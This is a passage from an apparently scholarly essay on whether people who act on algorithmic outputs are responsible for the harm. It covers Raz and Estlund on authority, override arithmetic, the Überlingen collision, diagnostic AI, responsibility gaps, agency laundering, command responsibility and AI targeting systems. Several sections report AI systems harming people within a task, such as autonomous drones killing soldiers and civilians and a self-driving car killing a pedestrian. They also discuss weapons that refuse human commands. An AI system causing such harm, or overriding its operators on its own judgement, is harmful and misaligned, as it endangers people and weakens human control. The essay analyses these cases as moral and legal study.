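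This account seems at first to help the critics, because a program that makes fewer mistakes than the officer seems to pass Raz's test, which would give its outputs the force of orders. The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a similar difficulty about human experts, and *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out the exchange. Darwall imagines that he would do well to follow a financial expert's instructions about his retirement savings without question. The expert seems to pass the test, but she has no standing to demand that he comply, and he does not have to answer to her if he ignores her.

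Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, only authority over belief. Darwall should believe that if he is to invest in a pension fund, he should choose the one she named. Once he believes this, he knows as much about that choice as she does, so obeying her would add nothing. McBride finds a further condition in Raz's reply, which is that the person who defers must be able to know that the other party knows better.

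So Darwall and Raz, who disagree about what authority is, would both deny that a fraud-detection program has any right to an officer's obedience. That is good support for the expert view. But the example also shows how little an expert's word establishes. The adviser's opinion is conditional, and so is the flag. At most, the flag supports the claim that if the agency is to stop payments to likely fraudsters, this claimant is one of them. McBride's condition also means that the officer needs better evidence than a vendor's brochure that the program is more reliable.

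The two kinds of authority may also be less distinct than the argument requires. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) observes that Raz can plausibly be read as giving every kind of authority the same basic structure, in which case an expert's opinion would replace the listener's own reasons, much as an order does. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that AI outputs should add to a user's reasons rather than replace them, partly because people who stop weighing evidence may lose the skill. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, so accuracy alone creates no duty to rely on them.

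That last argument seems insufficient. A thermometer has no expertise either, but a nurse who ignored it and went by the feel of the patient's forehead would be at fault. The relevant questions are whether the program is reliable and whether the officer has grounds for thinking so.

### Whether a machine can give an order

The expert view would be hard to defend if a machine could command someone. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a 2021 international law article, Grimal and Pollard ask whether an artificial intelligence could give an order to a human combatant. They imagine a chain of command with links that run from a weapon system to a person, and software that follows live battlefield feeds, estimates the value of a target and directs the people who decide. But they spend most of the article on the reverse case, in which a machine refuses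 a human order, and do not settle whether a soldier would have a duty to obey the machine.

The Rome Statute suggests that the soldier would not. Article 33 concerns orders from a government or a superior, and a program is neither. A commander could tell soldiers to treat a system's outputs as orders, but they would then be obeying the commander.

Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders will sometimes have a legal duty to use such systems. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian and take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. "Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances. If a commander has a missile that can abort when it detects a hospital beside the target, choosing a cruder weapon that kills more civilians may break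 the law. However, a commander with only a few such missiles may keep them for a more important use.

This duty does not depend on the machine having rank, since a commander would breach the same rule by ignoring a good map. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error by lowering the nose. They also mention that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. So the comparison supports relying on a machine only while it works.

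### When mistaken orders bind

Even if an output is enough like an order for the critics' comparison to hold, acting on it is not necessarily wrong, because some orders deserve obedience even when they are mistaken. The philosopher David Estlund argues for this in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* with the story of Jason, a jailer.

In an example of Estlund's, a jailer named Jason has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors tried hard to get it right, but they were fooled. Jason could let the man escape without anyone finding out. Estlund thinks Jason has a duty to carry out the 20-year sentence. For readers who disagree, he offers a second case, in which the prisoner did embezzle $1,000 but any sentence over five years would be indefensible. Few people think a jailer should secretly release him after five years.

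Jason has a duty to obey the order because the court, though mistaken, made an honest and competent attempt to punish only the guilty. Estlund tests this by replacing the trial with a vote on whom the citizens would like to see in prison. The procedure is fair because everyone, including the defendant, has one vote. But nobody has tried to find out who is guilty, so Jason can no longer say that someone else has looked into the question.

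Estlund extends the argument to soldiers. If a democracy has honestly debated whether a war is just and reached a reasonable but wrong answer, its soldiers may have a moral duty to fight. They do no wrong by obeying, although the people they kill are still victims of an injustice. An order loses this authority if it is not even close to what would be just on the facts as the authority sees them, or if the authority's view of those facts is not close to reasonable. No one's order can create a duty to torture. People who receive a mistaken order may also have to contest it before they comply. The argument does not excuse the defendants at Nuremberg, because no part of Nazi Germany's political system made an honest effort to ensure that the war was just.

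Many readers will resist the idea of a duty to help kill people who ought not to die. In a later article, *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) admits that the idea "intuitively rankles", and claims only that the alternatives also have drawbacks. The argument is easier to accept in a welfare office, where an agency can apologise and repay a benefit it wrongly stopped.

The office may also fail Estlund's conditions in other ways. One condition he lists in 2025 is that the authority has already considered any relevant evidence the soldier has. An officer who has just spoken to the claimant on the phone often has evidence that the program never received. Estlund also wants people to be able to recognise that the procedure tends to get things right. A jury trial is held in public, and the defendant can answer the charge. *Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, expresses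 doubt that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity, because they are so hard to understand. A simple scoring program with published error rates and a working appeal process would come much closer to a trial.

### When overriding makes things worse

If an output is evidence, the officer should follow it when that leads to fewer mistakes. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, each with a right answer of yes or no. The program gets 50 of them wrong, and officers working alone would get 150 wrong. The agency lets officers override the program, and they do so in 60 cases.

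When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If the 60 overrides correct 20 errors and introduce 40, the number of errors rises from 50 to 50 − 20 + 40 = 70. If they correct 40 errors and introduce 20, it falls to 50 − 40 + 20 = 30.

| How the agency decides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | – | – | 150 |
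| Program alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Program with 60 overrides, mostly mistaken | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Program with 60 overrides, mostly sound | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Overriding the program helps only if officers are right in more than half of the cases where they depart from it. The program is wrong in 5% of all cases, so 60 overrides chosen at random would catch about three errors. Officers who catch 20 do almost seven times better than chance, and they may correctly believe that they are good at spotting the program's mistakes. They still make the results worse, because their other 40 overrides replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

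On the other hand, officers who make 150 errors on their own, three times as many as the program, can still improve on its results if they know something about particular cases that it lacks. An agency that bans overrides because the program is more accurate on average could be giving up a reduction from 50 errors to 30. To find out, it needs to check a sample of overrides and count how many were right.

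The agency should also consider how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the first group's 20 corrections each saved an eligible person from losing their rent money, while the 40 spoiled answers each let through a small overpayment. The agency might reasonably prefer that result, even though the total number of errors rose.

These sums can justify a policy, but they are much less useful for judging blame in a single case. An officer has a good general reason to follow a program that is right 95% of the time, but that reason is weak if the file shows that the program has confused two people with the same name. An officer who overrides the program on solid evidence and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake but may not be to blame.

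### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Both had an automatic collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with such systems are at risk of colliding, the systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

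The air traffic controller in Zurich, Peter Nielsen, was covering two workstations alone and noticed the danger late. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the automatic system in their cockpit told them to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but Nielsen repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, also descended, as their own system had told them to. Nielsen did not know about either automatic instruction. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

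The Russian crew would probably have avoided the collision by obeying the machine. Instead, they deferred to a person with official authority who had less information than the equipment in front of them. This case counts against the assumption that human judgement is the safe choice in a conflict with a machine.

It is harder to blame the crew. The German accident investigators listed the continued descent among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late reaction. But they also found that the international rules and the instructions to pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators have since clarified that pilots should follow the automatic instruction even if a controller says the opposite.

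Überlingen also complicates the claim that outputs are only evidence. An instruction to climb works because the other aircraft is told to descend. If each crew treats its instruction as one consideration among several, the coordination fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major, perhaps the main, source of legitimate political authority. The collision warning has something like that practical authority, and pilots do well to let it replace their own judgement. It has this force because aviation authorities adopted a rule that everyone follows, so the rule-makers remain answerable for it. A fraud flag does not coordinate people's actions in this way, and an officer can pause to consider one without endangering anybody.

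### Refusing to defer as a fault

Medicine offers newer evidence that people can be wrong to trust their own judgement over a machine's. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Before it answers, a panel of AI "doctors" proposes diagnoses, debates them and chooses tests based on their cost and how much they are likely to reveal.

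The researchers used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 22% without reference materials and in 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

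A wrong diagnosis is also harder to correct than a wrong yes or no. An officer who rejects a mistaken "yes" is left with the right answer, "no", but a doctor who rejects a mistaken diagnosis still has to find the correct one among many. Overriding a diagnostic system is therefore less likely to produce the right answer than the benefits example suggests, unless the doctor has information that the system lacks.

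The study, a simulation, compared the system with physicians but did not test what happens when a physician overrules it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned. Park notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch, that hospitals usually send cases this difficult to specialists or a team, whereas the physicians in the comparison were generalists.

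Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large for a generalist to ignore. Suppose a family doctor sees that such a system suggests a rare and treatable disease, but sends the patient home without ordering the test or asking a specialist. If the patient then dies of that disease, "I use my own judgement" is a poor defence. Critics who treat deference as the suspicious choice tend to overlook cases like this, where the harm comes from ignoring the system.

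### Whether moral questions allow deference

The expert view is most convincing about facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a claimant has an undeclared job. It is less convincing about whether to stop the claimant's money. Wolff thought a rational person must always act on their own moral assessment, and that complying with a command for any other reason violates this duty. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, concentrates on non-moral facts when he discusses soldiers' mistaken beliefs. He accepts that a false belief can be reasonable if the available evidence is systematically misleading.

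Trusting an expert is harder to justify on moral questions, partly because moral judgements are hard to check. An agency can compare a program's fraud flags with what investigators later discover, but no later discovery will show that it was right to leave a family without rent money for six weeks during an inquiry. Without a track record, it is hard to know that anyone's moral judgement is better than one's own, so moral experts usually fail the condition that McBride found in Raz. People who take a moral conclusion on trust also may not understand why it is right, and will then struggle to explain it to the person it harms or to notice when the next case is different.

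These reasons call for caution but do not rule out moral deference. Raz replied to Wolff that it is immoral to insist on deciding for oneself if one would act worse as a result. He gave bias and weak resolve as reasons to doubt one's own judgement. An officer who knows that he tends to be harsh with young men might do well to follow a colleague's view of what is fair to them. He has long experience of the colleague and can ask for her reasons.

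In practice, an output often has a moral choice built into it. Suppose that of every 100 files the program flags, 70 involve fraud and 30 do not. Those figures are factual, and the officer can rely on them if someone has checked them. But the agency must also decide whether to stop all 100 payments at once, which would make 30 innocent people wait. That is a moral decision about how to treat people under uncertainty. Someone at the agency made it by choosing the score at which payments stop, so an officer who follows the flag defers to that person's moral judgement as well as to the program's arithmetic.

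### When an employer turns advice into a command

That person at the agency may go further and tell staff to follow every flag. The flag is still evidence, but the officer now also has an instruction from someone they are expected to obey, and may be penalised for overriding the flag, so the comparison with superior orders fits much better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the workplace to illustrate the limits of authority in Raz's theory. A manager's instruction to do a task one way can properly replace an employee's view that another way would be more efficient, but the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral may lie outside the manager's authority. An officer who thinks a form is badly designed should therefore use it anyway, but an instruction does not settle the objection of an officer who can see that a flag is about to cost the wrong person their rent.

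Estlund's example of the jailer suggests how to judge the instruction itself. If the agency tested the program on past cases, found that most overrides did harm, and gave claimants a quick way to appeal, its rule is an honest attempt to pay the right people. An officer could follow it in good conscience and still report the cases that look wrong. But suppose the agency chose the cut-off score to meet a savings target and never checked who was losing money. That resembles Estlund's vote on whom to imprison, and an officer who knows this cannot say that someone else has investigated whether the claimants were cheating.

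## The view that the blame lies higher up, or with nobody

An officer who works under a savings target might accept everything the critics say about obedience and still object that they are blaming the wrong person. The officer only clicked a button, while other people bought the program, chose the score at which payments stop and decided how many files each officer must clear in a day. Perhaps those people should answer for the harm. Or, if the program learned its rules from data, perhaps it is unfair to blame anybody.

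### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. Ordinarily, he wrote, a person can be blamed for what a machine does only if they had control over it and knew enough about it to foresee how it would behave. With a conventional machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. If a lift falls, the manufacturer is to blame unless the owner ignored the manual, in which case the owner is. But a learning program can keep changing its own rules after it leaves the manufacturer. The programmers did not write those rules and may be unable to read them, and the operator cannot predict them. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

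In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the argument to weapons. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

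This conclusion does little to excuse an operator. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will attack, there is a reason not to launch it, and people who launch it anyway can be blamed for taking the risk. Similarly, someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is responsible for the injuries even without knowing whom it will bite.

In criminal law the gap is harder to close, because contributing to an attack is not enough for guilt. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness. This is difficult when the attack resulted from something the software had learned, a misread sensor or a malfunction. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) infers that no single actor can definitively be held responsible, because developers, operators and the machine share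 the decision. That inference is hasty, since the people who share a decision may all be to blame for it.

Sparrow's example is now close to reality. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that about two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones, with software identifying the targets, killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. These were probably the first deaths of this kind. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law does not adequately cover such attacks because it governs human decisions. But Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the launch that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. People who know this have enough control and knowledge to answer for choosing the area, even if they cannot say whom each drone will hit. Autonomous weapons also killed three civilians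 in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Whether anyone is to blame for those deaths depends on where the operators sent the weapons and what they had reason to expect the weapons to do.

Matthias's argument does not apply to most office software. For example, it does not apply to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, or to Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, because both ran on rules that people had written.

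### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, but he points out that the same is already true of human soldiers. A soldier who fires on a vehicle he honestly takes for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable missile that goes astray. Vallini's misinformed pilot is in the same position. Heller argued in 2023 that this gap in criminal responsibility should worry us only if machines widen it. He expects machines will eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would narrow the gap.

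Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the accountability gap already exists but argues that nobody has to accept it. She thinks armies often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe an analyst who feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of civilian deaths, and a commander who believes the strike was within the limits and relied on good information. Civilians die, and everyone involved can believe that someone else was at fault. Software adds more people to this chain, including those who label the data and those who test the system.

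Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. Most military AI helps people choose targets, so an error usually belongs to both the person and the machine. Armies rarely publish figures for human mistakes, so there is no clear standard to compare a machine against.

Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* by asking what the moral objection would be if these weapons killed fewer civilians. He thinks there is better evidence for comparing them with soldiers than Bo allows, because psychologists have studied decisions under stress and armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. He adds that machines can train in more situations than soldiers can, and that no exercise can safely give a recruit a realistic fear of death. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and grants that machines may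 never be good enough to use in dense cities.

Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. Suppose soldiers wrongly destroy ten houses during a campaign, and prosecutors can prove someone's guilt in two of the cases. Autonomous weapons would have wrongly destroyed four, with nobody guilty. The number of wrongful attacks without a proven culprit falls from eight to four, although their share rises from 80% to 100%. Heller has good reason to prefer the autonomous weapons, because they wrongly destroy six fewer houses. Bo can still ask whether someone skipped a test or ignored a warning before those four attacks.

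Courts have not yet settled how they would answer Bo. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects the law to focus more on failures to supervise and on whether the people involved could have foreseen the risk. That would make it harder for an operator to use an honest mistake as a defence.

### Agency laundering

Sometimes a gap appears because someone has hidden their part in the decision. In 2017, reporters from the American news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at antisemites. They found a user category called "Jew hater" with just over 2,200 members. The system showed that this audience was too small and suggested adding others, including people interested in the "Second Amendment". The reporters added other antisemitic categories, and Facebook approved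 the advertisement with minor changes. When the story came out, the company said that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said that Facebook had "never intended or anticipated" this use.

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, use the case to illustrate agency laundering, which means using a technology or process to take an action in a way that keeps others from demanding an account of it. They set out five conditions, all of which they think Facebook met:

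1. Facebook was morally responsible for targeted advertising on its platform.
2. It gave an automated process a part in causing what happened there.
3. By selling advertisements through that process with little human checking, it implied that the results were relevant and appropriate.
4. This obscured how much Facebook's own choices had caused.
5. As a result, Facebook failed to account properly for those choices, such as saving on labour by letting the system run almost unsupervised.

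The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department whose head wants to abolish a subject. To avoid a quarrel, she gives the decision to a committee she has filled with people who agree with her, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. A second head also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but sets one up because she believes in democratic government. She has nothing to hide, and needs to explain only why she formed the committee.

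If a benefits agency's managers adopted a program because they thought it would find fraud more fairly, they can say so and show their tests. If they wanted to cut spending and chose a score that would stop many payments, telling a claimant "the algorithm flagged you" hides the decision to cut spending, and the claimant questions the algorithm when they should be questioning the managers.

Rubel and colleagues apply the term "agency laundering" even if Facebook was merely negligent. This seems to stretch the term, because a money launderer knows that the money is dirty and Facebook may not have known about the categories. But the company could still explain why it had checked so little, and its promise to fix the problem showed that it had the power to do so. This was therefore not a true responsibility gap, because somebody could answer for what happened.

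### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also escape blame by directing it at the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. In a passage that Bo quotes, Elish describes how automated systems took over more of the work of flying while responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot".

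In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. The car's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she was the only person criminally punished for a failure with several causes.

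In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that well-meaning rules can produce the same result. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee the outputs of government algorithms. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The policies therefore make faulty tools look safe, and allow vendors and agencies to "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level human operators".

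Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that its staff could oversee the tool. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. This puts the main burden on people who, unlike an officer with a queue of files, have the time and data to test the program. But the proposal should not excuse an officer who noticed a mistake and clicked "approve" anyway, since evidence that people usually miss errors has little bearing on someone who saw one.

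An agency can combine this tactic with laundering by telling the claimant that the system decided and telling an inquiry that the officer should have checked. Both statements may be partly true, but neither mentions the managers.

### Command responsibility

Military law had to decide when to hold distant superiors responsible long before computers, because generals rarely kill anyone themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they should have prevented or punished them. In 1945 an American military commission used the doctrine to convict General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. The verdict remains controversial, because there was little evidence that he had ordered the killings or known about them.

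Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out the modern rule. The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. A military commander is liable if he knew about the crimes or should have known. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

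The rule makes the superior guilty as well as the subordinate. Article 28 applies "in addition to" other grounds of responsibility, and nothing in Article 33, on superior orders, clears a soldier because his commander is guilty. After My Lai, the US Army tried Captain Medina and Lieutenant Calley separately, and acquitted Medina in 1971. Convicting Medina would not have cleared Calley, whose guilt depended on what he himself knew or should have known.

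The International Criminal Court may have to apply Article 28 to a war in which software helped to choose targets. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister. The warrants allege, among other things, that the two men are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza, which Israel denies. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) says the cases could let the court examine war crimes involving AI, but warns that this depends on many uncertainties, including whether anyone enforces the warrants.

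### Software as a digital subordinate

Command responsibility does not fit machines easily. It makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime, and a program cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a system that scans satellite images and flags a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat and pattern of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, and it turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. The people who approved the strike intended to hit the building but not to kill civilians.

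Scharf and Bazzy, who write with Israel's targeting programs Lavender and Gospel in mind, want judges to treat such systems as "digital subordinates". They adapt the three traditional duties of a commander:

- The duty to train subordinates becomes a duty to design and test the system so that it complies with the laws of war, and to correct its errors.
- The duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to stop it.
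- The duty to discipline falls on the people behind the system, since nobody can discipline software.

Commanders would also have to look for information about the system's weaknesses, and could not accept its recommendations blindly.

This reverses the picture of the machine as a superior. If the program is the operator's subordinate, an operator who says "the system decided" is like a lieutenant who blames a private. The comparison is attractive because it gives whoever has authority over a tool a duty to know how well it works. But Scharf and Bazzy admit that it is hard to prove what a commander should have known about an opaque system.

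They also want to count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts of the system they influence. This seems a mistake. The doctrine depends on effective control, and a programmer who finished her work two years before a strike has no control over how the army uses it. If everyone in the chain is a commander, the term no longer identifies those with the most power to prevent the harm.

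Their second proposal concerns accessories, people who help others commit crimes. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons to the attackers, knowing what they were likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous targeting system could similarly be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

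But the fighters Katanga helped intended to commit crimes, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that software has no intentions. They also treat consciously accepting a risk as a sufficient state of mind, although Vallini holds that the Rome Statute requires more. Their plan works better as a proposal to change the law than as a reading of it. They are right to reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault.

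### Companies that supply targeting systems

Much of the debate in 2026 has concerned the companies that build these systems. A firm that sells artillery shells usually has no further role after delivery. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) observes that many AI products need constant monitoring and updates while an army is using them, and that some armies may depend on the supplier's advice because they do not fully understand the product. Such a supplier may know the system's error rate this month and be able to reduce it, which would give it much more of the knowledge and control that responsibility requires than a shell manufacturer has.

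There are considerable legal obstacles to prosecuting those higher up. As Opinio Juris' *Profiting from Atrocity* (2025) notes, the International Criminal Court can prosecute only natural persons, so it could try an executive or an engineer but not the company. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, think that people who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons are highly likely to be liable under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute. They are probably too confident, because that provision covers only help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an executive who sells software to make money can deny having that purpose.

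The provision used against Katanga, Article 25(3)(d), is more promising for prosecutors because it can be enough that the helper knew the group intended to commit the crime. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the army's decision-makers had a criminal plan and that the executive knew about it. In a joint statement with other campaigners, Amnesty International USA named Microsoft, Google and Palantir among companies that "may have contributed to or enabled" Israel's access to data systems used in Gaza. Even if true, this would not establish what anyone at those companies knew or intended.

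National courts can convict companies. Lieber Institute's *From Nuremberg to Lafarge* describes how the cement maker Lafarge kept operating in Syria by paying the Islamic State. It became the first company convicted under an American law against giving material support to terrorist organisations. That law concerns designated terrorist groups, so it would not normally cover sales to a state's army.

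### What is lost when a machine replaces the subordinate

Human subordinates can refuse to carry out a crime, and punishing superiors and suppliers afterwards does not replace that protection. Dursi and Maples, the soldiers who refused to help at My Lai, did not save the villagers at the ditch, because Calley and Meadlo kept shooting. But an officer who wants a massacre has to find people willing to carry it out, and must worry that the others will report him. As Arendt argued, a leader is helpless if enough people refuse. A commander with a thousand obedient drones needs far fewer people to agree.

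Heller doubts the value of soldiers who can choose not to kill. He thinks that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill is more likely to make war crueller in the long run, and that compassion on the battlefield comes mixed with bias and negative emotions. That may be a fair answer to those who praise mercy, but it does not apply to Dursi, who refused to take part in a crime.

Whether replacing soldiers with machines would make atrocities rarer depends partly on what causes them. It should help where frightened or vengeful soldiers act against orders. But where commanders order the atrocity, replacing soldiers removes people who might have refused. At My Lai, the soldiers' anger and their officer's orders probably both played a part.

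In a 2021 article, *AI ethics and the banality of evil*, the philosopher Payman Tajalli made the more sweeping claim that AI systems designed to follow an ethical code or theory chosen by their makers are "Eichmanns", because they apply rules without thinking in Arendt's sense. He wanted designers to build something like thinking into these systems so that the systems would at least avoid wrong decisions.

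The comparison with Eichmann makes machines look worse than they are and understates his guilt. Arendt blamed Eichmann because he could have thought about what he was doing, which a program that merely follows rules cannot do. Rules can also be good, and a drone that never fires on people with their hands raised would have behaved better at My Lai than Calley did. Tajalli's worry is stronger if it concerns who controls the rules. Arendt saw respectable Germans exchange one moral code for another within a few years, and a government could replace the rules in every drone it owns with one software update.

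One response is to build weapons that refuse unlawful commands. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block attacks that break the laws of war. Grimal and Pollard's missile that aborts near a hospital is a simpler example.

Such a weapon would need to recognise an unlawful attack. Heller thinks this often means classifying what is visible, since a soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Bo replies that many states still struggle to train systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive is harder still. Scharf and Bazzy cite Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, who says that no fixed number of deaths can be acceptable for a whole category of targets. So a weapon that can refuse might be able to follow something like the rule on manifestly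 unlawful orders, which also leaves doubtful cases unresolved.

A weapon that wrongly refuses an order could also get soldiers killed, so commanders will want a way to overrule it. But a commander who can overrule the weapon whenever he likes can make it carry out the massacre. Requiring a second officer's consent and a permanent record would help, partly because it would put another person back in a position to refuse.

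Companies can refuse too. According to *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge blocked the label in March 2026. Another developer, OpenAI, dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024 and adopted narrower limits. A company that refuses can stop far more than one soldier can, but its managers can reverse the refusal for everyone at once.

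### Whether the superior's blame reduces the operator's

Blaming the manager more does not make the officer less guilty. Two men who push a stranger off a bridge together are each fully guilty of murder. People often speak of blame as if it were divided like compensation, which is a fixed amount. If the agency repays everything the claimant lost, the officer has nothing left to repay.

Superiors can still reduce an operator's blame by limiting what the operator can know or do. Bo cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier decisions in a system made inevitable. If the agency hides from its officers that 30 of every 100 flags are wrong and gives them one minute per file, an officer who misses a false flag deserves little blame.

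It is the ignorance and the lack of time that excuse the officer, not the manager's guilt. Suppose instead that a flood had destroyed the agency's test results and left a backlog so large that officers could spend only a minute on each file. The officer would have the same excuse, although no manager had done anything wrong. Each person's blame therefore has to be judged separately:

| What happened before the wrong decision | Is the manager at fault? | Is the officer at fault? |
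|---|---|---|
| The manager hid the error rate, and nothing in the file looked wrong | Yes | No |
| The manager hid the error rate, but the officer saw that the flag named the wrong person | Yes | Yes |
| The manager tested the program and warned staff, but the officer ignored an obvious mismatch | No | Yes |
| Both took proper care, and the program still made a mistake | No | No |

Only the last case leaves nobody to blame, and even then the agency owes the claimant the money and an explanation. In the second case, the manager's deceit does not excuse the officer, because the officer had already seen the mistake it might have hidden.

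## Whether the person could see that the output was wrong

An officer who saw the mistake and went ahead anyway has no excuse, but many false flags cannot be spotted, because they appear on the screen in the same format and with the same kind of score as true ones. Private Meadlo, by contrast, needed no further information to know that he was about to shoot children. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt that the operator's defence is like the soldier's.

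Legally, Meadlo could at best claim a mistake of law, which rarely excuses, while an officer who acts on an algorithm's incorrect flag has made a mistake of fact. How far that protects the officer depends on what they could have found out and whether they had any reason to check.

### Why orders seldom mislead about facts

In Vallini's example, a pilot bombs a site full of civilians because his superior has told him it is an arms depot. Vallini thinks there is no legal reason to punish him. A rule against killing civilians cannot influence a pilot who has no idea that he is killing them. International criminal law exists partly to counteract orders that make atrocities look like duties, but this order described a lawful target.

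Punishment might still teach the next pilot to check more carefully. That is an argument for punishing negligence, but international criminal law punishes negligence only in military commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes.

Vallini regards orders that mislead soldiers about the facts as anomalies. An army cannot coordinate thousands of people using false information, so it tries hard to keep its commanders' information accurate. A superior may still deceive his own men, as General Jack D. Ripper does in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*.

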